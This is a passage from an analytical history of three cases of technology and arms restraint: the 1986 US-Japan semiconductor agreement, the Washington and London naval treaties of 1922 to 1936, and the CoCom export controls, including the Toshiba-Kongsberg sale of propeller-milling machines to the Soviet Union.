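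These results weaken the case for defending DRAM at any cost, but they cover only memory chips. Langlois and Steinmueller consider whether companies also needed DRAM to learn how to make good processors, and they call that fear groundless. American companies caught up in CMOS, the manufacturing technology that came to dominate the industry, by making processors and other kinds of memory. The growth of personal computers gave them enough volume to practise on.

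### Why Japan lost its lead

Japan's share of the world chip market peaked at 52 percent in the late 1980s, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, while the agreement's price rules were in force. This timing fits poorly with the popular account that the United States used the agreement to break Japan's chip industry. At the end of the 1970s, American companies had held over 60 percent of the market and Japanese companies under 30. By mid-1985 the two groups each had about 45 percent, by Irwin's figures. American companies had regained a slight lead by 1992, after the price rules had ended, but Japan's industry did not collapse. NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi were the three largest sellers of chips in 1987, and in 1996 they still ranked second, third and sixth by revenue.

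The agreement could have done slower damage by discouraging investment. Flamm argued that some Japanese companies held back on new factories because of pressure from MITI. Parsons checked this against company accounts for 1980 to 1997 and found mixed evidence. Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, kept its chip investment at about 15 percent of the value of its chip production from 1987 to 1989, while the industry's ratio was rising. But NEC's ratio rose from 8 to 15 percent over the same years, and Fujitsu's also rose. The accounts don't separate memory from other chips, so DRAM investment could have fallen without showing in the totals.

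Sumita and Shin, also cited by Parsons, made the opposite argument, that the agreement led Japanese companies to invest too much in DRAM. About 60 percent of the companies' capital spending went to DRAM between 1988 and 1992. This is a more plausible way for the agreement to have hurt them. High DRAM profits gave them a reason to expand production of a chip that Korean companies were also learning to make, while the more profitable growth was in processors.

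Exchange rates also turned against Japan. The dollar fell from an average of 238 yen in 1985 to 130 in 1988, according to Dataquest's *Final Market Share Estimates* (1989). A company that needed ¥1,000 for a chip would have had to charge $4.20 in 1985 and $7.69 in 1988, 83 percent more. The stronger yen may have hidden the problem at first, because it raised the dollar value of sales in Japan and so inflated Japan's share of the world market. Langlois and Steinmueller think the currency's most important long-term effect may have been on Japanese consumer electronics makers, the chip industry's main customers.

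Those customers were also becoming less important. The share of chips sold on the open market that went into computers rose from 40 percent in 1989 to 52 percent in 1994, while the share that went into consumer goods and cars fell from 28 to 23 percent. Japan's large electronics companies sold incompatible personal computers, which kept the market for each system small. In the United States, many specialised companies built machines to a common standard, and most of those machines needed an American processor. By 1994 American companies made 66 percent of the world's microprocessors and related chips, including 31 percent made by Intel, while Japanese companies made 29 percent.

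Langlois and Steinmueller consider this shift in demand the main reason for the American recovery. They also give some credit to the retreat from DRAM, which forced companies such as Intel to concentrate on chips in which design mattered more than manufacturing cost. Smaller companies could design chips and pay manufacturers in Asia to make them, without owning a factory. More new American chip companies were founded in the mid-1980s, when the established companies were in crisis, than in any earlier period.

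American factories also improved. A GAO study cited by Langlois and Steinmueller found that their share of usable chips rose from 60 percent in 1986 to 84 percent in 1991. Japanese factories improved from 75 to 93 percent, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9.

Finally, Japan's boom ended. Fujitsu cut its chip investment from ¥160 billion in 1991 to ¥63 billion in 1992, and Hitachi cut its own from ¥110 billion in 1990 to ¥60 billion in 1992. Parsons points out that the cuts would also fit a theory that Japanese companies limited their capacity to make room for the 20 percent target. It is impossible to tell from the investment figures which explanation is right, though a recession is enough to explain the cuts.

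The agreement may have contributed to Japan's decline by speeding up Korean entry and rewarding Japanese companies for staying in DRAM. It cannot explain why Japan missed the market for personal computer processors, where the agreement set no minimum prices and the Americans made their largest gains. Irwin adds that the agreement did not even protect American companies at home, where the market share of those that sold chips to others fell from about 83 percent in 1986 to 70 percent in 1992.

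### Sematech as a rival explanation

Some Americans credited the recovery to Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American companies founded in August 1987 to improve chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid almost half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. Sematech tested production equipment but did not design or sell chips. Members sent engineers to its plant in Texas for up to 30 months.

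Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared research spending by members and non-members, using accounts from 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. After allowing for lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes from year to year, they found that membership reduced the companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year. If the companies were pooling work that each would otherwise have done alone, they could learn as much for less money, but then they had good reason to cooperate without a subsidy.

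The result provides little evidence about whether Sematech revived the industry, which Irwin and Klenow call exceedingly difficult to test. Their estimates of Sematech's effects on profits, investment and productivity were much less informative. The sample included only six of the 14 founding members, and companies had chosen whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the method did not account for.

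Sematech's strongest claim to success is in chip-making equipment. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Figures from Sematech's annual report, reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine, show that the United States regained the lead in equipment sales after 1990 and had 49.7 percent of the world market in 1995, compared with Japan's 42.9 percent. Three members, Micron, LSI Logic and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the shift had taken Sematech away from its original purpose of developing processes for more advanced chips.

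Intel contributed about $17 million a year to Sematech and said that it had saved $200–300 million through better production as a result. Even if that is right, Sematech did not create the growth in demand for processors that Intel already made, though it may have helped American companies meet it.

### Washington, Tokyo and Beijing

In early 1993 Ronald Brown, President Clinton's commerce secretary, praised the 1986 and 1991 agreements for producing results and promised to extend the approach to other industries. Economists have been more critical. According to Irwin's history, the American industry obtained extraordinary help from its government, but that help did not revive it. Bown emphasises the unintended effects, including the boost to Korean companies and the profits that Japanese companies could spend on their next generation of chips.

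Some Japanese accounts focus on unfairness, such as an industry memoir published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan and titled *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*. *半導体の歴史* ("History of Semiconductors"), by the head of a Japanese chip company (Okuyama, 2013), goes further and raises the possibility that Americans deliberately built up Korean companies to weaken Japan's. The evidence is that by 1989 Intel, which had left DRAM, was selling about $100 million worth of chips made by Samsung and other contractors. That does not establish a plan against Japan, since Intel no longer made DRAM but still had customers who needed memory.

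Other accounts from Japan put more weight on business decisions. The museum's own history says that Japanese companies missed the personal computer market. Paul Nadeau, writing for the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo after the American chip controls of October 2022, concluded that American innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy, rather than the trade agreements, decided the outcome.

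Chinese commentators have drawn a warning from the episode. In 2019, after Washington restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei, the South China Morning Post's *Lessons from an old trade war* quoted an unnamed adviser to the Chinese government as saying that the United States was using similar tactics against China. Zhang Monan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, said that high technology "follows the law of the jungle". The article wrongly places the American tariffs in 1985, before the agreement. The United States imposed them to punish Japan for failing to carry out the agreement. The article also describes Japan's lost dominance without weighing the causes that had little to do with American pressure.

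Zhang did not expect China to repeat Japan's experience. Japan depended on the United States for its security, which limited its ability to resist, while China has a huge domestic market that foreign companies want to reach. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, recommended that China develop its own technology and work more closely with Europe and Israel so it would have less to lose from American restrictions.

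## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a direct limit on its strongest weapons, whereas the 1986 Semiconductor Agreement did not limit how many chips it could make. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. The battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936, and the three countries mostly kept to them. But their navies turned to other kinds of warship, and many Japanese officers never forgave the men who had accepted the ratio.

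### The building race and the American offer

Navies of the time measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battle cruisers. The United States began building ten battleships and six battle cruisers in 1916 and continued after the First World War. Japan planned to have eight of each. Britain had the largest fleet, but much of it was ageing, and its government feared falling to third place.

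The naval race was expensive for Japan, Britain and the United States. Japan's naval budget rose from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. The United States could best afford to continue, but Congress wanted to spend less and pressed President Warren Harding to call a conference.

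On 12 November 1921 the Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by listing ships to scrap, many of them by name. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) gives the British and Japanese shares, and The Spectator (1921) gives the American one. The final column below comes from *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

| Tons to scrap or cancel | New ships | Older ships | Hughes's total | Total agreed |
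|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 228,000 | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,000 | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 289,000 | 160,000 | 449,000 | 415,000 |

The United States offered to give up 15 unfinished ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Britain would mostly lose old ships. The totals changed because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had hurried to finish. In exchange, the Americans could complete two more battleships and the British could build two new ones.

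### What the treaty limited

The three powers, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these ceilings:

| Tons allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

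The tonnage limits used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or spare boiler water. AI has no equally simple unit. The capital-ship limits applied to replacement tonnage, so the fleets did not match the 5:5:3 ratio exactly at first. Britain would have about 559,000 tons of capital ships once it had completed its two new ones.

The treaty also limited individual ships. A new capital ship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, although each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls it would otherwise have to scrap. Any other warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a country could build as many of these as it wanted.

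The signatories agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, except for two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927. After the ten years, they could replace ships that were 20 years old.

### Why Japan wanted 70 percent and accepted 60

Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would have to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. According to the historian Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the American fleet would be only 43 percent stronger if Japan had 70 tons for every 100 American tons, but 67 percent stronger, and so strong enough to attack, if Japan had 60. American planners made much the same calculation, so they held out for 60.

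Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, had designed the fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, but he had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States in a race. When he consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo, they replied that 70 percent of American strength was "absolutely mandatory" but that a successful conference was "absolutely imperative" (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). Hoffman, a US Marine officer who defended the naval treaties in 1991, estimated that without a treaty Japan would have ended up with about 55 percent of American strength, slightly less than it got by signing.

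Kato Tomosaburo also obtained limits on Pacific bases in return. Article XIX barred the United States from building new bases or strengthening existing ones in Guam, the Philippines or the Aleutian Islands. Britain accepted the same restriction in Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it in Formosa (now Taiwan) and several other island groups. Hawaii, Singapore and Japan's main islands were exempt. Hughes gave up little in practice, since he expected Congress to refuse money for large bases in Guam and the Philippines.

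American code-breakers helped Hughes stand firm. A small New York office under Herbert Yardley, later known as the Black Chamber, read the Japanese delegation's telegrams, and the U.S. Army credits it with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, gives a more measured account, in which some translations revealed disagreements within the Japanese government but others arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already reported.

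The intercepted telegrams probably mattered less than the story suggests. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept the proposal. The Americans could learn from the telegrams that Japan would give way, but Japan did so because it was already in a weak position.

### How the smaller fleet could be the stronger one

In 1927 an American admiral, Hilary Jones, told Japanese negotiators that even with a fleet half as strong as America's, Japan would practically have parity in its home waters. He was in effect assuming that only half of American strength would reach a battle there.

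On paper, the United States had 525,000 tons of capital ships to Japan's 315,000. If it kept 105,000 tons in the Atlantic, and another 157,500 tons were under repair, broke down on the voyage or were lost to submarines, the remaining 262,500 tons would meet a Japanese fleet 20 percent larger. Without strong bases in Guam or the Philippines, damaged American ships would also have to travel far for repairs.

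The ratio also protected the United States. If half of Japan's fleet reached California, its 157,500 tons would face up to 525,000 tons of American ships. Arthur Tiedemann, a historian quoted by Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the treaty secured both countries' home territories but gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters". Japan was therefore weaker overall but dominant in the region it cared about most. China, which lay in that region, had no say in the ratio.

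### Cruisers, submarines and carriers

Hughes had also proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan to 60 percent of those figures. The 1922 treaty included neither limit. Hughes had not proposed a limit on naval aircraft, because a country could easily adapt commercial planes for military use.

The limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was intended to keep cruisers small, but navies soon began building to the maximum, which became standard. These ships were known as "treaty cruisers", and Japanese planners came to regard them as "semi-capital ships". By Hoffman's figures, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction by 1927, compared with 155,000 for the United States.

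Japan also built large, fast submarines. From 1923 its war plans assigned them to attack the American fleet during its long voyage west, so that fewer battleships would arrive for the main battle. This was a direct response to the 60 percent ratio, which limited how many battleships Japan could have.

The 1922 treaty limited carrier tonnage, but set the limit far above what any country had. The United States had one small carrier of 12,000 tons and was allowed 135,000 tons. The treaty also let a country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* began as capital ships and were converted under this rule. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history published by the US Navy, think these rules contributed significantly to the rise of the carrier.

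Few admirals had wanted that outcome. According to Hoffman, the US Navy's planning board after 1922 ranked battleship modernisation first among its budget requests and new carriers last. When the limits were about to end, the navy asked for more battleships than carriers. The treaty had shifted money towards carriers, which proved more important in the Pacific war, although its negotiators were trying to save money on battleships.

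### London, 1930

A conference in Geneva tried to limit the smaller ships in 1927 and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed over cruisers. Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted equality. A second attempt, in London in 1930, succeeded with these terms for Japan:

| Type of ship | Japan's share of the American limit |
|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (8-inch guns) | about 60% |
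| Light cruisers and destroyers | 70% |
| Submarines | 100% (52,700 tons each) |

The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Japan's naval staff had demanded 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines, and it received neither. Japan already had more than 80 percent of American heavy cruiser strength, so it would have to wait while the Americans caught up. The United States softened this by promising to delay completing three of its cruisers, which would keep Japan's actual ratio above 70 percent until the treaty expired in 1936. The powers would negotiate again in 1935.

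This kind of compromise works only if both sides expect the next negotiation to go well. The Japanese officers who opposed the treaty looked only at the disadvantage it gave Japan, which seemed permanent, and ignored the temporary advantage that came with it.

### Checking compliance

The Washington treaty did not provide for inspections. Each country had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship, and give the ship's weight and dimensions. It also had six months to disable ships marked for scrapping, by removing the guns, ammunition and other essential equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

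This was enough to control the number of battleships, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. It was much less effective for weight, which an observer cannot tell by looking at a ship. Japan understated the displacement of some new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, or 30 percent of the limit. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also about 3,000 tons too heavy. Britain complained about how far the Americans were modernising old battleships. Hoffman found no sign that the extra weight affected any battle.

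Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato*, roughly twice the permitted size, in 1934 but laid the keel in 1937, after the limits had expired. The ship therefore did not violate the treaties, though people often cite it as a violation. The design work is still a warning about breakout, because the treaties let a country lawfully design ships to build once the limits ended.

### Revolt in the Japanese navy

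Kato Tomosaburo's chief naval adviser in Washington was another admiral, Kato Kanji, who thought the United States was dictating an unequal treaty. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, he shouted through tears that war with America had begun for him. Kato Tomosaburo overruled him, but died in August 1923. By then the naval and army staffs had adopted a defence policy that treated a clash with the United States as inevitable.

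The treaty also ended careers. The 1922 entering class at Japan's Naval Academy was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and Asada notes that three of the young officers involved in a political assassination in May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts. In the fleet, Kato Kanji tried to make up for the missing ten percent with dangerous night exercises. In August 1927, four cruisers collided during one of these exercises, causing 120 casualties, and Kato then told his commanders that they needed more such drills.

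By 1930 Kato Kanji was head of the naval staff and had campaigned publicly for 70 percent. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's support to get the London treaty approved. Six weeks after winning approval he was shot, and he died after months of illness. Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute describes how Kato Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters from influential posts.

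The Japanese navy's demand also changed, from enough ships to win a defensive battle in 1921 to a "common upper limit" by the mid-1930s. This meant equality with Britain and the United States, which the navy wanted largely as a matter of status. The new demand was harder to negotiate, because countries can settle on a ratio between 60 and 70 percent, but there is no obvious compromise between equality and inequality.

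In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, after Britain and the United States refused parity, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty limiting the size of ships, but it had little effect without Japan. Japan laid down the *Yamato* and two large carriers over the next two years, and in 1938 Congress approved a larger American fleet.

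### Did the treaties help or harm?

Defenders credit the treaties with ending a costly race and keeping relations fairly calm in the 1920s. According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the treaties saved money and improved relations for a time. The three powers clearly saved money on the ships they had been building in 1921. But Bruce Berkowitz argues in *Calculated Risks*, his book on arms control, that governments would have cut battleship spending even without the treaty.

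John Maurer disputes this in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer. The American navy had insisted on completing its 1916 programme, and Britain expected to build at least eight new capital ships in reply. Most participants therefore expected a treaty that allowed a large build-up, and Hughes surprised them. Congress might still have cut the American programme, but Britain and Japan could not have relied on that.

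Critics say the treaties left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known American naval history of the Second World War, blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Costlow adds that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap. He quotes a warning in a Japanese government paper of September 1941 that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked three months later, while it still had an advantage.

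Hoffman replies that Congress was cutting the navy before the treaty existed, and never built what the treaty allowed. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 surface ships and six submarines. In 1936 Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers, just under its limit, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own. The two carrier fleets were therefore about equal, despite the treaty's 5:3 ratio. The ratio limited what Japan could build, but the United States could have a lead only if Congress authorised the ships.

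Hoffman's evidence is strong for the 1920s, but it also weakens his own side's case, because if Britain and the United States would have spent just as little without the treaties, the treaties deserve less credit for the savings. Costlow's argument has a similar problem. He argues that arms control mostly confirms what governments have already decided, but also that it stopped them from rearming when they should have.

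The opportunity Japan saw in 1941 owed at least as much to the years after 1936, when no treaty limited either side, as to the treaty years. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) points out that President Roosevelt at first continued to show restraint after Japan had left the treaty system, hoping to bring it back to negotiations. A state that keeps to a limit after its rival has abandoned it gives that rival a head start.

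It is harder to tell whether the ratio provoked Japan. The ratio gave Kato Kanji a grievance that he used for fifteen years, and he might have had far less influence without it. But the Japanese navy had already named the United States as its hypothetical enemy in 1907, and Japan's expansion in China had causes unrelated to battleships.

Not all Japanese officers thought the ratio harmed Japan. In 1928 a navy committee concluded that the Washington treaty was "on the whole advantageous", because it limited two countries that could easily outbuild Japan. The officers who later abandoned the treaties were betting that the Americans would not try to do so. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan.

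## CoCom: keeping the Soviet bloc behind in technology

From 1950 to 1994, the members of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, withheld weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced civilian goods from the Soviet bloc to keep its technology behind their own. Unlike Japan, which signed the naval treaties, the Soviet Union never signed an agreement with CoCom. NATO had chosen to rely on better technology rather than match the bloc in troops and weapons, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), so it had a strong reason to protect its lead.

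### An agreement among suppliers

Seven countries, including the United States, Britain and France, set up CoCom in November 1949. West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953. By 1989 the members were Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, as Mastanduno records.

CoCom's members signed no treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that they had ever put their agreement in writing. Secrecy helped member governments avoid opposition at home. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the goods CoCom restricted, stayed outside to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally.

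At first the United States could put great pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the bloc, but it never did. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in CoCom because they also wanted to keep weapons from the Soviet Union, but they disagreed with the United States about civilian goods.

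### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members could not sell the most sensitive industrial goods without permission. They could sell some others in limited quantities, and had to monitor how buyers used the rest. By one estimate that OTA cites, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. It had 149 items in 1976.

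CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to request an exception at the committee's weekly meeting in Paris. Members rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet American companies accounted for about 40 percent of that year's requests, largely because they led in computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy, according to the National Academies.

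CoCom could not punish a member that ignored it. A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale, which happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee.

### Quarrels over what to restrict

In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipes for a Soviet oil pipeline. It expected Britain to block an embargo in CoCom, so it went through NATO instead. West Germany made several companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not follow. OTA found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making.

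Some members suspected others of using security as an excuse to hold back competitors. French officials told OTA that countries blocked sales of products they could not yet make, then dropped their objections once they could. American companies complained that their rivals ignored the rules. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes the case of Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington first refused, then relented because France was already supplying similar machines. But the French had never asked CoCom's permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom turned the American company down.

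Washington also required foreign companies to get an American licence before reselling certain American goods. No other member did this, and some thought it infringed their sovereignty.

### Computer limits that kept moving

CoCom decided which computers to restrict partly by their processing rate, measured in bits per second. American limits on chip exports to China since 2022 have also used performance thresholds. Such thresholds are easy to specify, but ordinary products soon exceed them.

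Under rules that took effect in January 1985, members could freely export computers that processed fewer than 2 million bits per second and had small memories. *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S* (Lachica, 1985) gives the Apple II as an example. Any member could veto the sale of a computer that processed 48 million bits per second or more (Mann, 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*). In July 1990 CoCom raised the limit for free export to 275 million bits per second, according to Tech Monitor. The new limit was almost six times the speed at which members could veto a sale under the 1985 rules.

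Sales from outside CoCom undermined the export controls on personal computers built around Intel's 80286 processor. In early 1988 the United States was willing to lift controls on most of the older 16-bit machines, such as the IBM PC XT, but wanted to keep them on more powerful ones (*West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). By July 1989 the Commerce Department had found computers of the restricted type on sale from 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom. Factories inside the Soviet bloc, in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, were already assembling some desktop machines. Soviet customers could buy from Taiwan instead of the United States, so American companies that obeyed the controls lost sales.

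The department therefore lifted export controls on these computers, effective 15 August 1989. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney objected that the computers would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess" (Goodwin, 1989, *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*). Less than a year later, CoCom lifted controls on most computers with the next processor, the 80386.

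Controls on finished computers had become pointless, but Soviet manufacturing still lagged. In 1991 Soviet manufacturers could not match Intel's 80386 processor, according to a joint American and Russian study cited in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998).

Supercomputers took longer to reach the same point, because the early ones were large, rare and dependent on the maker's support. But by 1993 ordinary engineering workstations had reached the American threshold for a supercomputer, and the Clinton administration raised it about tenfold. Industry representatives were already pointing out that buyers could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers by swapping in faster processors.

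### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. Propeller blades curve in several directions, so a milling machine cuts them more accurately if it can control movement along many axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines that could control three or more axes at once to the Soviet bloc.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine. The chipmaker Toshiba owned 50.8 percent of Toshiba Machine. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines and software for designing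 propellers.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting two-axis machines for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and MITI's inspectors did not question this. The machines went to a shipyard, where two were in place by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million, and these were working by late 1984.

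Japanese officials said an employee of the trading company exposed the sales in a letter to CoCom in December 1985, after failing to get money for his silence. Pentagon officials said they pieced the story together from several clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in the CIA's in-house journal, dates the first American intelligence on the sales to early or mid-1986. Japan denied the sales three times. A Detroit newspaper published the story on 27 April 1987, ten days after Reagan imposed tariffs over the Semiconductor Agreement, and Japan admitted the breach soon afterwards.

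American officials and politicians made large claims about the damage. According to Wrubel, one Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to respond. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from 10 miles. King's College London found estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion and concluded that the true cost was hard to determine.

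The machines probably helped the Soviet Union make better propellers, but the evidence does not show that they account for most of the reduction in submarine noise. The Victor III submarine's quietness had already alarmed the US Navy in the late 1970s, according to National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy*, before Toshiba Machine signed any contract. Engines and hull coatings also affect how much noise a submarine makes. Some American officials later concluded that the famous nine-axis machines were making propellers for aircraft carriers and the five-axis ones were making them for submarines. Toshiba, which had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for the job.

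The people describing the damage had interests too. According to *The Toshiba Case*, many Defense Department officials used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. Some members of Congress used it to stir up the anger at Japan that was already growing because of the trade deficit.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Toshiba's chairman and its president resigned, as did four Toshiba Machine executives. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the machine sales, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sales themselves had passed before the arrests (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its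 manager. In August 1988 Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions against the companies, which the Reagan administration had opposed.

### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products:

| Technology | Soviet lag behind the United States |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory (RAM) | 3–5 years |
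| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The CIA expected the lag to grow, and thought it would be several years longer if quality and production volume were included. American intelligence was less confident about the American lead in military technology in general. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, a 1983 estimate, put the Soviet Union about five years behind but found that it had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies.

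In 1985 the CIA listed nine causes of the Soviet lag in computing, all of them domestic. Central planning made it hard to respond when a design changed. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, and managers had little reason to risk trying something new. Secrecy led institutes to repeat one another's work. Officials also feared that computers would weaken their control over information.

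The decision to copy Western machines made the lag harder to close. The Soviet Union and its allies based their main family of mainframes, Ryad, on IBM's System/360 and later System/370. This saved research costs and let them use IBM's software. But engineers had to wait for a Western product to copy, and the CIA estimated that a team needed one to four years to work out how to reproduce a microprocessor. Engineers then had to adapt the design to Soviet factories. Both generations of Ryad arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts.

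One sale offers a rough test of how much access to Western technology helped. In the 1970s a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory, with extensive documentation. The factory, in Yerevan, could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory the year the factory opened.

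One factory is too little evidence to conclude that controls made no difference. The CIA also thought that Soviet progress depended heavily on acquiring Western hardware and software, and that a complete factory or detailed manufacturing knowledge could temporarily narrow a particular gap. Controls probably mattered most for the equipment used to make chips and disks, which was harder to copy than a finished computer. They probably lengthened a lag that Soviet planning and copying would have caused anyway, but the CIA did not estimate by how many years.

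The shortages also fell mostly on civilians. The CIA believed that high-priority military projects had enough computers, while ordinary factories and the Soviet Union's allies went without. The main military exceptions were systems that needed very fast computers, such as missile defence.

### What the controls cost

The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) estimated that strict export controls had cost American technology companies $9.3 billion in sales in 1985 and eliminated 188,000 jobs in the economy, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The panel, led by a former Air Force chief of staff, also found that the controls had not significantly improved national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. It recommended bringing American controls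 into line with those of the allies. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study.

Lost sales overstate the economic damage, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* points out. If a company loses a $100 sale but uses the same workers and materials to earn $90 elsewhere, the country loses $10.

The Pentagon argued that weak controls cost far more. In 1985 it estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology added $20–50 billion a year to Western defence spending, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*. But the estimate covered only the harm from technology that the Soviet Union had obtained despite the controls, so it did not show how much the controls had kept out.

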